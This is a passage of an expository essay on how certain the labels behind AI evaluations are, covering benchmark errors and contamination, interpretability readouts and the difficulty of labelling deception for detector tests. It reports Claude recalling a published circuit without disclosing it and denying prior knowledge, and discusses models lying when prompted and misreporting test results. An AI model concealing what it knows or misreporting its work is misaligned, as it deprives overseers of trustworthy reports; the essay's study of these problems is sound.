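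On questions the method flagged, one reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with the label 78% of the time, compared with 38% for comparable models. If 5% of a benchmark's labels were wrong, that difference would raise its score by two percentage points relative to the others. The developers trained it on 40 million pairs of answers from public datasets, which may overlap with the benchmarks. They may also have chosen training data or versions of the model that did well on these tests. Land and Bikel could not check either explanation, because Skywork has not released the training data for this model. A model might also match the labels without either of these causes, by using the same rule of thumb as the people who made them.

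OpenAI found more direct evidence in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not specify. The model's written reasoning included the detail that such a parameter had been added to the software around version 4.1, so it had evidently learned the contents of the repair from a later release. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the problem, for at least some tasks.

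Scores on SWE-bench Pro raise the same suspicion. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80% of all tasks must pass broken ones that make up at least 10% of the set. Some broken tasks have tests that an incomplete repair can pass. This was the fault the engineers named most often for 9.4% of the set, but the agents found it in only 4.1%. If the agents were right, models must also have passed many tasks with misleading or incomplete descriptions, whether by luck, by guessing the project's conventions, or from memory.

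Faulty labels can help show whether a model has seen a benchmark's answer key. A model that answers correctly may have solved the problem or seen the key, but ability does not explain why it would repeat an arbitrary mistake. Unusually high agreement with labels known to be wrong is therefore a reason to examine the model's training data.

### When experts disagree

Some labels, like the verdicts on an offensive joke, are hard to call right or wrong. One question that Land and Bikel flagged shows two solutions to a geometry problem, one in a short paragraph and the other in numbered steps. Both correctly give 37°, so labeling one as better records a preference for its style.

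Sometimes two experts disagree because the question is incomplete. Medical reviewers working with Truong and colleagues found questions about what is "second most common" that didn't specify a place or year, though the answer varied with both. Doctors in two countries could give different answers and both be right. Adding the place and year to the question leaves one correct answer.

Some questions in the Thai exam have expected answers that depend on cultural norms, so no missing fact would settle them. The evaluator could instead ask which answer Thai examiners expect. That question has a single correct answer, but it is about examiners. Similarly, whether a comment is toxic may have no single right answer, so an evaluator could ask whether most people in a particular group find it toxic. That question does have one, and the evaluator can estimate it by asking enough people in the group.

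Evaluators often use too few raters per item. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes a simulation based on real ratings, including 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 people had rated for toxicity. The simulation varied the number of items and the number of raters per item, and tested how reliably each combination showed that one model was better than another. The usual one to five raters per item were often not enough, and evaluators often needed more than ten.

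The best way to divide a budget between items and raters depended on what the evaluators wanted to know. To find out whether a model matches the majority's view, it was generally better to add items, probably because extra raters improve a close majority label only slowly, while extra items let the labeling errors average out. If 60% of people find a comment toxic, the majority of a five-person panel will call it non-toxic about 32% of the time, and the majority of an eleven-person panel still will about 25% of the time. But to find out whether a model can tell that comment from one that 95% of people find toxic, evaluators need more raters per item, since a majority vote would give both comments the same label. With the right balance of items and raters, about 1,000 ratings in total could be enough.

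Korn and Welty add that even when a single truth exists, it may not be measurable. Agreement among raters does not prove that one exists, since they may all find a joke harmless only because they come from the same place.

### Passing the tests or satisfying a maintainer

Tests give the same verdict on the same code, apart from occasional technical trouble. The people who maintain an open-source project are less predictable when they decide whether to accept a change. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 repairs by five AI models, without being told whether a person or a model had written them. They rejected roughly half of the repairs that had passed the tests, even after METR allowed for noise in their decisions.

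METR measured the noise by including 47 repairs that people had written and the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% would become 50%. After this adjustment, the tests still gave the models scores about 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers did, compared with 35 points before it.

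The adjustment is uncertain because it rests on only 47 human repairs. The true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, so the same 34% could become anything from 62% to 42% after adjustment. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. Dividing by 68% also assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI repairs as often as good human ones, and that they never accept a bad repair. But METR got similar results with a lower standard, which passed any repair the maintainer thought was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human repairs met that standard.

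Some of the rejected repairs did not fix the reported problem, or broke something else. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which might not bother a user who wants the calendar to stop crashing but matters a great deal to a maintainer who will have to read the code for years. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many repairs went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality, so the test score went up while the maintainers accepted hardly any more of them. An evaluator who looked only at the tests would have seen progress in making repairs work, but not that the maintainers would still reject them.

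METR does not conclude that this was the best the models could do. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later ones may do better. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally use, and the issues were old.

METR's results need not conflict with OpenAI's, because the two reviews used different samples and standards. OpenAI found tests that rejected correct repairs in many of the tasks it reviewed, but it had picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, where such tests are most likely to turn up. METR asked maintainers to review 31 repairs that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and they found a valid repair for only one issue. The maintainers' standard was stricter, since they could turn down a correct repair for being poorly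 written. Tests can also be too strict in some tasks and too lax in others, so an average score may look about right by accident.

### What builders leave out

Builders can also make labels more certain by choosing questions whose answers are easy to check. FrontierMath requires each answer to be a definite object, such as a whole number, that a program can compare with the key. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a forum post by someone who has helped select problems for mathematics competitions, argues that this restricts what a benchmark can test. The writer thinks a problem with a numerical answer could in principle need as much creativity as a proof, but found such problems surprisingly hard to write, and heard the same from others. This is one person's experience, though it fits a common complaint that numerical problems reward calculation. The corrections to FrontierMath also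 show that the gain in certainty is limited, because the program can check that an answer matches the key but mathematicians still have to get the key right. Proof checkers partly remove the restriction on what a benchmark can test, by letting researchers use problems that ask for a proof.

Another method is to keep only questions on which the checkers agree. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, includes a question only if two experts answered it correctly. One part of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, includes an item only if two language models gave it the same label. For SWE-bench Verified, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and the final set has 500. These filters tend to remove cases that are hard to judge, and they do not guarantee that the rest are right. Land and Bikel's method still flagged 10% of the items in that part of RewardBench 2, and the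 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks still contained the faults that OpenAI later found.

Removing vague requests from a software benchmark may matter a lot, because working out what they mean is a large part of a programmer's job and the benchmark would no longer measure it. The descriptions in SWE-bench come from discussions in which users and maintainers often wrote back and forth before anyone knew what the change should do. Vague requests still make bad test items, because nobody can say in advance which repair is correct.

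Expert-graded benchmarks can include such work. OpenAI points to its own GDPval, for which specialists write the tasks privately and trained reviewers judge each solution as a whole. OpenAI calls this resource-intensive but increasingly necessary. The reviewers' verdicts will be noisy, as the maintainers' were, so a stable score requires several verdicts on each solution or a great many solutions.

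### Cleaned benchmarks

Making labels more certain can also make a benchmark more informative, because faulty labels can hide differences between models. Vendrow and colleagues made GSM8K-Platinum and other "platinum" benchmarks by removing or correcting faulty questions in tests that leading models had almost mastered. When the best models get only 1% or 2% of questions wrong and 5% or more of the labels are faulty, most of the models' apparent errors come from the faulty labels.

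Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and the answer key is wrong on 50 of them. The better of two models makes 10 mistakes, all on correctly labelled questions, and scores 94%. The other makes 40 mistakes, 20 on correctly labelled questions and 20 that happen to match the wrong keys, and scores 95%. With the 50 bad questions removed, the better model scores 98.9% and the other 97.9%. DeepSeek-R1's rise may have had a similar cause, though a grading program that marked its answers wrong because of their form could have produced the same result.

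The platinum labels were still open to doubt. An expert in mathematics assessment, working with Truong and colleagues, reviewed questions their method had flagged and found 16 more invalid ones in GSM8K, although some of these may have been grading faults, which Vendrow and colleagues had not looked for. The cleaning was useful even so, because an answer marked wrong on a cleaned question is much more likely to be the model's own mistake. When a model makes such a mistake on a school maths problem, the evaluator learns that it can't be relied on for easy sums.

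Cleaning GSM8K removed little useful information because its writers meant each problem to have one answer, so any ambiguity was an accident. An evaluator who cleaned real bug reports the same way would have to discard every report that didn't explain the problem clearly. The remaining labels would be more certain, but she would no longer know how the model handles the reports that most need a programmer's judgement.

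## Can readings of a model's internals serve as ground truth?

Two models can get the same test score in different ways. One may fix the calendar program by working out which years have a 29 February, and the other by repeating a repair from its training data. To tell them apart, an evaluator might look at the activations the models compute on the way to an answer. These are among the most certain records in the field, because anyone with a copy of a model can run it again on the same text and get the same numbers, apart from small rounding differences between computers. But she can't tell from the numbers alone which model remembered the repair. For that she needs a readout, which interprets the numbers and claims much more than they establish by themselves.

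### From numbers to a readout

After the words "The keys to the cabinet", a language model should continue with "are" and not "is". Suppose a researcher wonders whether a model keeps track of whether the subject is plural. She records the activations in one layer after the word "cabinet", and might go on to make five claims:

1. The layer produced these 2,000 numbers.
2. A certain weighted sum of the numbers is high for her sentences with plural subjects and low for the others.
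3. The sum also predicts whether the subject is plural in new sentences.
4. The model uses the sum to choose between "is" and "are".
5. The sum represents the subject's being plural.

Researchers call such a weighted sum a direction because the weights define a direction in a space where each list of 2,000 numbers is a point.

The first claim could be false only because of a mundane error, such as a script that recorded the wrong layer. The second is easy to establish but means very little, because with 2,000 adjustable weights and only 1,000 sentences, a computer can almost always find a weighted sum that separates the two groups perfectly, even if someone sorted the sentences by tossing a coin.

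To test the third claim, the researcher needs new sentences in which the subject and the nearest noun differ in number, such as ones that begin "The key to the cabinets", because the two match in many sentences. To test the fourth, she has to change the sum and observe what the model does. For the fifth, she has to rule out other names that fit the same results. If the sum is also high after "you", even in a letter to one person, then "the next verb is 'are'" is a better name than "the subject is plural".

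Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that researchers often establish a claim like the third but word it like the fourth or fifth. Their example is a model's refusal of harmful requests. If some activations in a layer predict refusal, then refusal can be decoded from that layer, but the layer may not produce it. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they affect refusal under the tested conditions. The researcher still hasn't shown that she has found the only mechanism, or that it will work against new ways of tricking the model.

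Joshi and colleagues also think that claims about what would have happened on one particular prompt are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for some of these claims, because researchers can run a model again on the same prompt with one internal value changed, which they can't do with a patient or an economy. But they can't test what would have happened on the same sentence if the model had taken the subject to be singular unless they already know which values to change.

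### Probes

A probe turns the weighted sum into a probability. If h₁, h₂ and so on are the activations, a simple probe calculates

P(plural) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)),

and a computer adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible.

A probe's high accuracy on new sentences shows that the activations contain information about the subject, but the model may never use it. Similarly, someone could count how often the letter "e" appears on a newspaper's front page, though the editor didn't consider that number when choosing the headlines.

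A probe may also learn the answer from its labels rather than find it in the activations. Some researchers use a small neural network as a probe instead of a weighted sum, and such a probe can learn a great deal this way. If the activations reveal only which noun is the subject, the probe could memorise which nouns are plural. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check called a control task. The researcher gives every word a random category, so that "key" might always be 3 and "cabinet" always 7, and trains the same kind of probe to predict these categories. The model can't have learned them, because they are arbitrary, so a probe that does well must have memorised them.

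Suppose a weighted sum gets 95% right on plurals and 60% on the random categories, and a neural network gets 97% and 92%. The weighted sum is less accurate but is better evidence about the model, because the neural network could have memorised nearly everything. Researchers tried several other ways to balance a probe's accuracy against its complexity, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) says they never settled how to do it.

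Control tasks help only to rule out memorising. To find out whether the model uses the direction, the researcher has to intervene, for example by raising the sum after "The key to the cabinet" and checking whether the model switches from "is" to "are". Joshi and colleagues note that a direction from an accurate probe can fail this kind of test. If the direction passes, she has shown that it can affect the verb, at least in her sentences and with a change of that size. The model might never produce such a large value by itself.

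### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what the researcher has labels for. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large collection. It might have 30,000 features, for instance, and use about 50 of them for any one word. A typical version learns its features by minimising

‖a − â‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …),

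where a is the list of activations, â is the rebuilt list, and f₁, f₂ and so on are the strengths of the features. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activations, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Nothing in the formula requires a feature to have a meaning that people would recognise, or the model to use it.

Each feature is named afterwards, typically by a language model that reads passages where the feature is active and proposes a description, such as "legal contracts". Researchers then score the description by how well it predicts where the feature is active in other text. The score is evidence for something like the third claim in the list.

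A high score for descriptions of an autoencoder's features may not even be evidence that the model has learned anything. According to Joshi and colleagues, Heap and colleagues found in 2025 that these scores can be high even on random structure. This can happen because a network with random weights still turns different words into different activations. An autoencoder trained on such a network could have a feature that is active only on the word "Paris", and the description "the word Paris" would be perfectly accurate. To interpret a score, a researcher therefore needs to compare it with the score the same procedure gives for an untrained network. If descriptions score 80% on the trained model and 75% on the untrained one, most of that 80% is not due to training.

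Features that beat this baseline can still have the wrong names. Joshi and colleagues cite mathematical results showing that, without further assumptions, no method can recover the underlying variables from unlabelled data. For example, if every complaint in a collection of texts is about a hotel, nobody can tell from those texts whether a feature represents complaints or hotels. Adding praise for hotels and complaints about trains can help separate the two, but a researcher must first think of the possibility that the feature represents hotels.

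### Circuits

Some researchers look for circuits, which are small sets of a model's parts that are responsible for a particular behaviour. In a language model, these parts include attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones, and MLP blocks, which process the information at each word. The best-known circuit is for indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, in this case "Mary".

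The main tool for finding circuits is activation patching. The researcher runs the model on the sentence above and on a second version in which Mary gives the drink, so the answer is "John". She then runs the first sentence again, but replaces the output of one attention head with the output it had on the second sentence. If the probability of "Mary" drops from 90% to 40%, the head's output matters to the choice of name. Running the model again for every part takes a lot of compute, so researchers often use formulas that estimate the effects of all the patches at once.

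Patching can provide evidence that a model uses information, which a probe cannot, but the result depends on the second sentence. Sheng and Fu (2026) point out in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* that different heads can appear necessary depending on whether the second sentence swaps the two names or changes the wording. A patch with no effect is also ambiguous, because the head may be irrelevant or its output may contain the same relevant information for both sentences.

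A part can matter to a task without revealing anything about how the model does it. A computer can't add numbers without its power supply, but the power supply doesn't do the adding. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested for this by extracting circuits from five models for six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions. Circuits built from attention heads and MLP blocks contained largely the same parts from one example of a task to the next. With one method of estimating the patching effects, the typical task circuit covered 89% of the circuit for a single example. Removing these parts usually hurt the model more than removing random ones. But removing the circuit for a different task hurt almost as much, with an average difference of only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy. Circuits for different tasks shared most of their MLP blocks.

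Li and Subramani then built circuits from individual neurons inside the MLP blocks. These were much more specific to their tasks, but the recurring neurons made up only about 4% of the circuit for a typical example. The circuits also depended on the method used to find them. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the share of parts in either circuit that belong to both. Two methods applied to the same task produced circuits of heads and blocks with an overlap of 0.23, while one of those methods applied to two different tasks produced circuits with an overlap of 0.56. An evaluator who used one method's circuits as ground truth would therefore mark most of the other method's answers wrong, with no obvious reason to prefer the first method.

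Sheng and Fu compared circuits from two versions of a model by listing the ten highest-scoring attention heads in each. The lists overlapped a good deal when the program broke ties between heads by a fixed rule, but much less when it broke them at random, so some of the apparent agreement came from the rule.

### Published explanations as an answer key

Once researchers have a circuit, they try to explain what each part does. This takes experts a long time, so several groups have tried to automate it, and they need a way to check the automated explanations. The obvious answer key is the published work of human experts. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried this with six published analyses in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. Two were about indirect objects, and the other four were about choosing a later year than the one given, completing an acronym, naming an object's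 colour, and tracking which box contains what. The original researchers had sorted 143 parts, nearly all of them attention heads, into 25 groups and described what each group did.

Haklay and colleagues built an agent on the language model Claude Opus 4.1. It received the list of parts, 20 example texts per task and standard tools, including activation patching. For each part, it looked at results, wrote down three to five hypotheses, chose the next experiments, and repeated this until it settled on an explanation. On average it used the tools 14 times per part. Claude then sorted the parts into groups. A second language model, GPT-5, judged which published description best matched each explanation.

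The agent did fairly well by this standard, although it did not consistently match the experts. A simpler system, which gave Claude a fixed set of results and immediately asked for an explanation, did about as well. The agent had done more of what a good researcher does. For example, it tested whether a head that responded to people giving things would also respond to a company sending a proposal to a client. The agent got no credit for this, because the judge saw only the final explanations. The judge also had to choose one of the published descriptions, and the task about years had only two, so even a vague explanation had a fair chance of a match.

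Some of the answers in the key were doubtful. One published analysis calls a head in the model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token (a word or word fragment) just before the current one, giving that token weight when gathering information. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this pattern, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them.

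The label is still partly accurate, since in a long text, a head that attended to earlier tokens at random would favour the previous one far less than 42% of the time. The label also originally described the head's role in sentences about indirect objects, where it may behave more regularly than in ordinary text. But someone who reads only the name "previous-token head" would expect the head to favour the previous token nearly always.

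The task about boxes raised the same problem on a larger scale. The published analysis describes 40 heads as "value fetchers", which find the object in the relevant box and copy it forward. Haklay and colleagues tested these heads on 500 examples. Only 12 of the 40 attended most to the correct object in at least half of them, and one did so in 2%. The output of another pointed most strongly to a wrong object in 66% of cases. Some of these heads may contribute to fetching in ways that attention does not reveal, but one description is unlikely to fit all 40.

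The agent may also have known the answers in advance. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude what it knew about the best-known circuit for indirect objects, without giving it any experimental results. Claude listed heads by number and explained their roles. It named all three heads that copy the correct name and all four that suppress the wrong one, though it put two extra heads in another group. GPT-5, the judge, could also recall parts of the circuit. During the experiments, Claude never mentioned recognising the task, seldom used the published terms, and made mistakes in its explanations, so a reader of its reports could easily have concluded that it had worked everything out from the evidence.

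For the task about boxes, Claude consistently denied knowing the published result, but when given a single example, it still guessed an algorithm much like the published one. The literature contains only a few well-studied circuits and a few kinds of head, so an informed guess is often right.

To find out how much the systems relied on evidence, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the experimental results for the indirect-object task. They replaced each result with

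(1 − α) × the real result + α × a shuffled version of it.

Explanations were hardly any worse at moderate noise but got much worse when α rose above 0.7, so memory alone cannot account for the scores. The results at moderate noise are harder to interpret, because Claude may have relied on memory, or the real pattern may still have been visible through the noise.

### Marking explanations without experts

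Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that requires no published answers. They reason that if two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. They separately exchanged the weights that determine where a head attends and the weights that determine what it passes on. They use the average change in the model's predictions as the distance between the two heads.

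A good grouping should put heads that are close together in the same group. The silhouette score measures this. For each head, let a be its average distance to the others in its group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. Its score is

(b − a) / max(a, b),

which is near 1 if the head clearly belongs to its group and negative if it would fit better elsewhere. Averaging over all the heads gives these scores for five of the tasks. The last column gives the rank correlation between a grouping's silhouette score and its agreement with the published groups:

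| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups, on average | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects (GPT-2 Small) | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Indirect objects (Pythia-160M) | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.51 |
| Colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | 0.38 |

The published groups score higher than random ones every time, so the measure clearly picks up something. But their scores are still low, and the score for colours is practically zero. Either the published groups are poor or the measure misses what their members have in common, and we can't tell which from the score. For instance, two heads in different layers might do the same job with differently arranged inputs, so exchanging their weights would still do damage.

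Haklay and colleagues cite the correlations as evidence that the measure captures meaningful structure, but those correlations rely on the published groups, the answer key they had just found reasons to doubt. This resembles the regress that Collins described for gravitational-wave detectors, though here too there is independent evidence, since the distances come from the model's behaviour and not from anyone's descriptions. More fundamentally, the measure evaluates only the groups, not their names. An agent that grouped the heads perfectly but called every previous-token head a "value fetcher" would score just as high. Haklay and colleagues present the measure as a proof of concept that leaves several problems unsolved.

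### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Careless work alone might explain doubtful answers in an answer key. A harder problem is that careful work can produce several incompatible explanations that all pass every test. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable.

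Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm for this checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed the function perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logical operations, and found about 536 per circuit on average, or 45,543 in all.

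One neuron can have two interpretations. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes "or" if the researcher counts any activation above 0.25 as "on", but "and" if she sets the threshold at 0.75. Its activation represents how many inputs are 1, and the two readings simplify that in different ways.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two possible algorithms and looking for places in the network that behaved like their steps. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to neurons. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the circuit method rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one explanation.

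The totals overstate the disagreement because two circuits that differ by one harmless connection count separately. Passing the circuit test shows only that a circuit could do the job alone, but not that the whole network relies on it. Still, the two algorithms involve different intermediate steps, and both passed a test based on interventions. Choosing the simplest explanation did not resolve the disagreement, because several could be equally simple.

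*Causal Abstraction* (2023) recommends interventions to guard against "just-so" stories, explanations that have nothing to do with a model's workings, and offers a theory of when an algorithm correctly describes a network at a higher level. Suppose an algorithm for the indirect-object task has one intermediate step, which records whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned. A researcher looks for a formula, called an alignment map, that rewrites a layer's activations so that some of the new numbers stand for this step. She replaces those numbers with the ones from a different sentence, converts the result back into activations, and lets the model finish. If the algorithm is right, the model's answer should change exactly as the algorithm's would.

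Sutter and colleagues proved that such tests are uninformative if the map can be as complicated as the researcher likes. Their theorem has several conditions, mainly that no layer loses information about the input and that every output can be reached from every layer. When the conditions hold, a perfect map exists between any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task that fits into the network. Roughly, because no information is lost, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input and compute the algorithm's step itself. Because every output can be reached, the map can then set the activations to ones that lead to the required answer.

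The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, but their experiments also covered networks that cannot. Using a neural network as the map, they matched the indirect-object algorithm perfectly to untrained language models with random weights. The map itself had performed the task, as an overpowered probe can. The success of maps limited to weighted sums instead rose during training, roughly in step with the model's own ability.

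One reply is to allow only such simple maps. This is reasonable if models store the relevant information in simple directions, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that models do not always do this. They also know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be. They found that simple maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even simple maps may learn part of the task.

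A more promising reply is to test the map on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with entirely different names, it did badly. Their other maps had passed tests on new sentences, but those sentences used familiar names. A map that has learned how the model handles people's names should work for names it hasn't seen, so this test can separate at least some real explanations from invented ones, though it cannot guarantee that only one explanation will remain.

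Other researchers reply that explanations don't have to be unique if they are useful. Méloux and colleagues mention that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how the interpretability team at Google DeepMind has made usefulness its aim, moving away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models and towards measuring progress on proxy tasks. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025), who leads this work, gave the example of research at Anthropic on whether a model is aware of being tested, where simply pushing the model's activations in one direction worked better than more complex methods.

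This is a good reason to use a method, but it doesn't make the method's readouts suitable as ground truth. If two explanations agree about every possible intervention, as the two theories of mechanics do about every experiment, it doesn't matter which one researchers choose. But explanations of a model usually agree only on the cases someone has tried. An evaluator who uses a readout to check a model's statement about itself needs the readout to be right in that particular case, which may be untested. Researchers also need a proxy task with its own labels to show that a readout is useful, so they still depend on some other ground truth.

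### Networks with a known algorithm

Researchers can build the answer into a network instead of relying on published explanations. Tracr, which David Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a compiler that translates a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Anyone can then look up what an attention head does in the program. Researchers trained the networks in InterpBench to carry out a known algorithm in chosen parts, and this training makes their weights more like those of ordinary models. If a circuit-finding method selects the wrong parts of such a network, the evaluator can mark it wrong without asking an expert.

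Networks built to implement a known algorithm probably provide the most certain labels in interpretability. These labels are not trivial, because a method has to recover the algorithm from thousands of numbers. But the compiler could have a fault, and training may give a network a second route to the answer that its designers did not intend. Non-identifiability also remains, because the labels describe how someone built the network, and another algorithm might describe the finished network equally well.

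Knowing what task a network performs is different from knowing which algorithm it uses. Méloux and colleagues knew which function their networks computed, and still found thousands of explanations of how the networks computed it. Sheng and Fu trained transformers to choose the next step in simple Lean proofs, with fixed rules and randomly chosen names. They know which rules each proof needs, but the network might apply them in many ways. Their setting is still useful because some proofs combine rules that others use separately. In one model, removing the parts that appeared only in the circuit for combined proofs made the model worse at those proofs but largely preserved its performance on the simple ones. That result supports a claim about what those parts are for, even without ground truth for the algorithm.

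The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) includes ordinary language models, whose underlying programs nobody knows. Methods have to locate circuits or the variables of a proposed algorithm. For the ordinary models, scores depend on how well the selected parts reproduce the model's behaviour or respond to interventions. Méloux et al. and Sutter et al. showed that many different answers can pass these kinds of test. Using models people care about makes the benchmark more relevant, but leaves the correct answers uncertain.

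How far a method's success on a constructed network carries over to an ordinary one depends on how alike the two networks are. Failure is more informative than success, because if a method cannot find an algorithm that someone deliberately built in, there is little reason to trust it to find an unknown one. A method that succeeds may still fail on ordinary models, because a compiler puts each step in a separate place, and the method could depend on that separation. The circuits that Li and Subramani extracted from ordinary models shared most of their parts across unrelated tasks.

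The small experiments don't clearly show what happens in large models. Méloux and colleagues found more explanations as networks grew, but fewer when they trained one network on several functions at once, at least for up to four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. They accept that language models may differ, but think that anyone who expects the problem to vanish with size should explain why. Researchers might better test a method on a series of increasingly complex networks whose algorithms are known. If the method stayed accurate as complexity increased, they would have some reason to trust it on the next network. They can also train an otherwise ordinary model to have a known trait, though they still wouldn't know the algorithm that produces it.

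Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, instead build the readout into the model. Their company, Guide Labs, trained Steerling-8B, a language model that passes information through a layer with named concepts before producing each word. The score for each possible word is an exact sum of contributions from the named concepts and from a remainder that covers everything else. Suppressing a concept removes its contribution, so researchers can show that the model uses the concept without separately searching for a circuit. Guide Labs reports that the model's average benchmark results are within about 10% of those of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

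The exact sum supports the claim that the model uses a concept, but not that the concept has the right name. The names come from a collection of over 33,000 concepts, and the company trained a program to label the model's training texts with them. If that program often labelled hotel reviews as complaints, the model would learn the mistake, and "complaint" would make an exactly measurable contribution to sentences about hotels.

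## Can a model's beliefs and intentions be labelled with confidence?

People can tell whether a hotel review is a complaint by reading it, but they can't tell whether a model is lying just by reading its answer. Suppose a model reports that all the calendar program's tests passed when two failed. It may have misread the log, it may be playing a careless programmer because the prompt asked for one, or it may want the user to stop checking. The report could be word for word the same in each case.

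Researchers would like a detector that picks out real attempts to deceive, such as a probe on the model's activations or a second model that reads the transcript. To find out how often the detector misses a deception or raises a false alarm, they have to run it on examples already labelled deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nobody has the right examples yet. They are mainly worried about strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. Labelling an example of this depends on what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve, which a transcript does not record.

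In practice, researchers use simpler rules. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), which takes its examples from the Liars' Bench dataset, counts a reply as a lie if the prompt told the model to deceive and the model answered wrongly about a statement it otherwise gets right. Two people who apply this rule will nearly always agree. But to conclude that the model lied, they have to assume that it still believes the correct answer it gave in another conversation, and that it now says the opposite because it doesn't want to tell the truth.

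### Reflexes, roles and changed beliefs

Some dogs whine at the door as if they needed the toilet, then go out and play. Such a dog misleads its owner, but it may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it probably isn't thinking about what the owner believes.

They raise the same doubt about a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice. An evaluator could have Alice say that she has looked up the right answer. If the model still gives her a wrong answer, it is more likely to be responding to her name than trying to change her mind.

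Role-play makes labels uncertain in a different way. One prompt in MASK, an honesty benchmark, casts the model as a secret service agent who guards classified documents and knows about an incident that nobody else has noticed. The President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro described how it snapped to attention and locked eyes with him, then assured him that they were. MASK would label this answer dishonest, but the stage directions suggest that Gemini was writing fiction, in which case it was not lying to the user.

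Smith and colleagues also asked several models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use. Every model except Gemma rated most parts of MASK as much less plausible than a set of prompts from real users. This result is suggestive, but they acknowledge that a model may not consider whether a prompt is realistic until asked.

A prompt may also change what the model believes. When Gemini was playing a character from MASK, telling it it could stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. This rarely worked when the prompt had simply told Gemini it was Qwen, a model from another company. Smith and colleagues conclude that this prompt had changed Gemini's belief about its own identity. If so, "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake, and anyone who compared it with Gemini's usual answer would wrongly label it a lie.

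The paper rejects the explanation that Gemini was just obeying the prompt, because Gemini did drop the identity when it was told "Pretend you are Qwen" and then given permission to stop role-playing. That test seems weaker than the paper suggests. Permission to stop role-playing cancels an instruction to pretend, but a model told only "you are Qwen" was never asked to pretend, so an obedient model might keep calling itself Qwen whatever it believed.

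### What would count as a belief?

Smith and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system has a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by supposing that it does. This works well for dogs, because people know roughly what dogs want. If a hungry dog runs to a cupboard, it presumably believes that there is food inside. People are unsure about a language model's goals as well as its beliefs. In an ordinary conversation, the model also only produces text, so it cannot act in a way that contradicts its words.

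The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Ben Levinstein proposed more specific conditions in 2024 for calling something inside a model a belief:

- Accuracy: it mostly matches the facts on subjects the model should know about.
- Coherence: it fits together logically, so that the model does not represent both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true.
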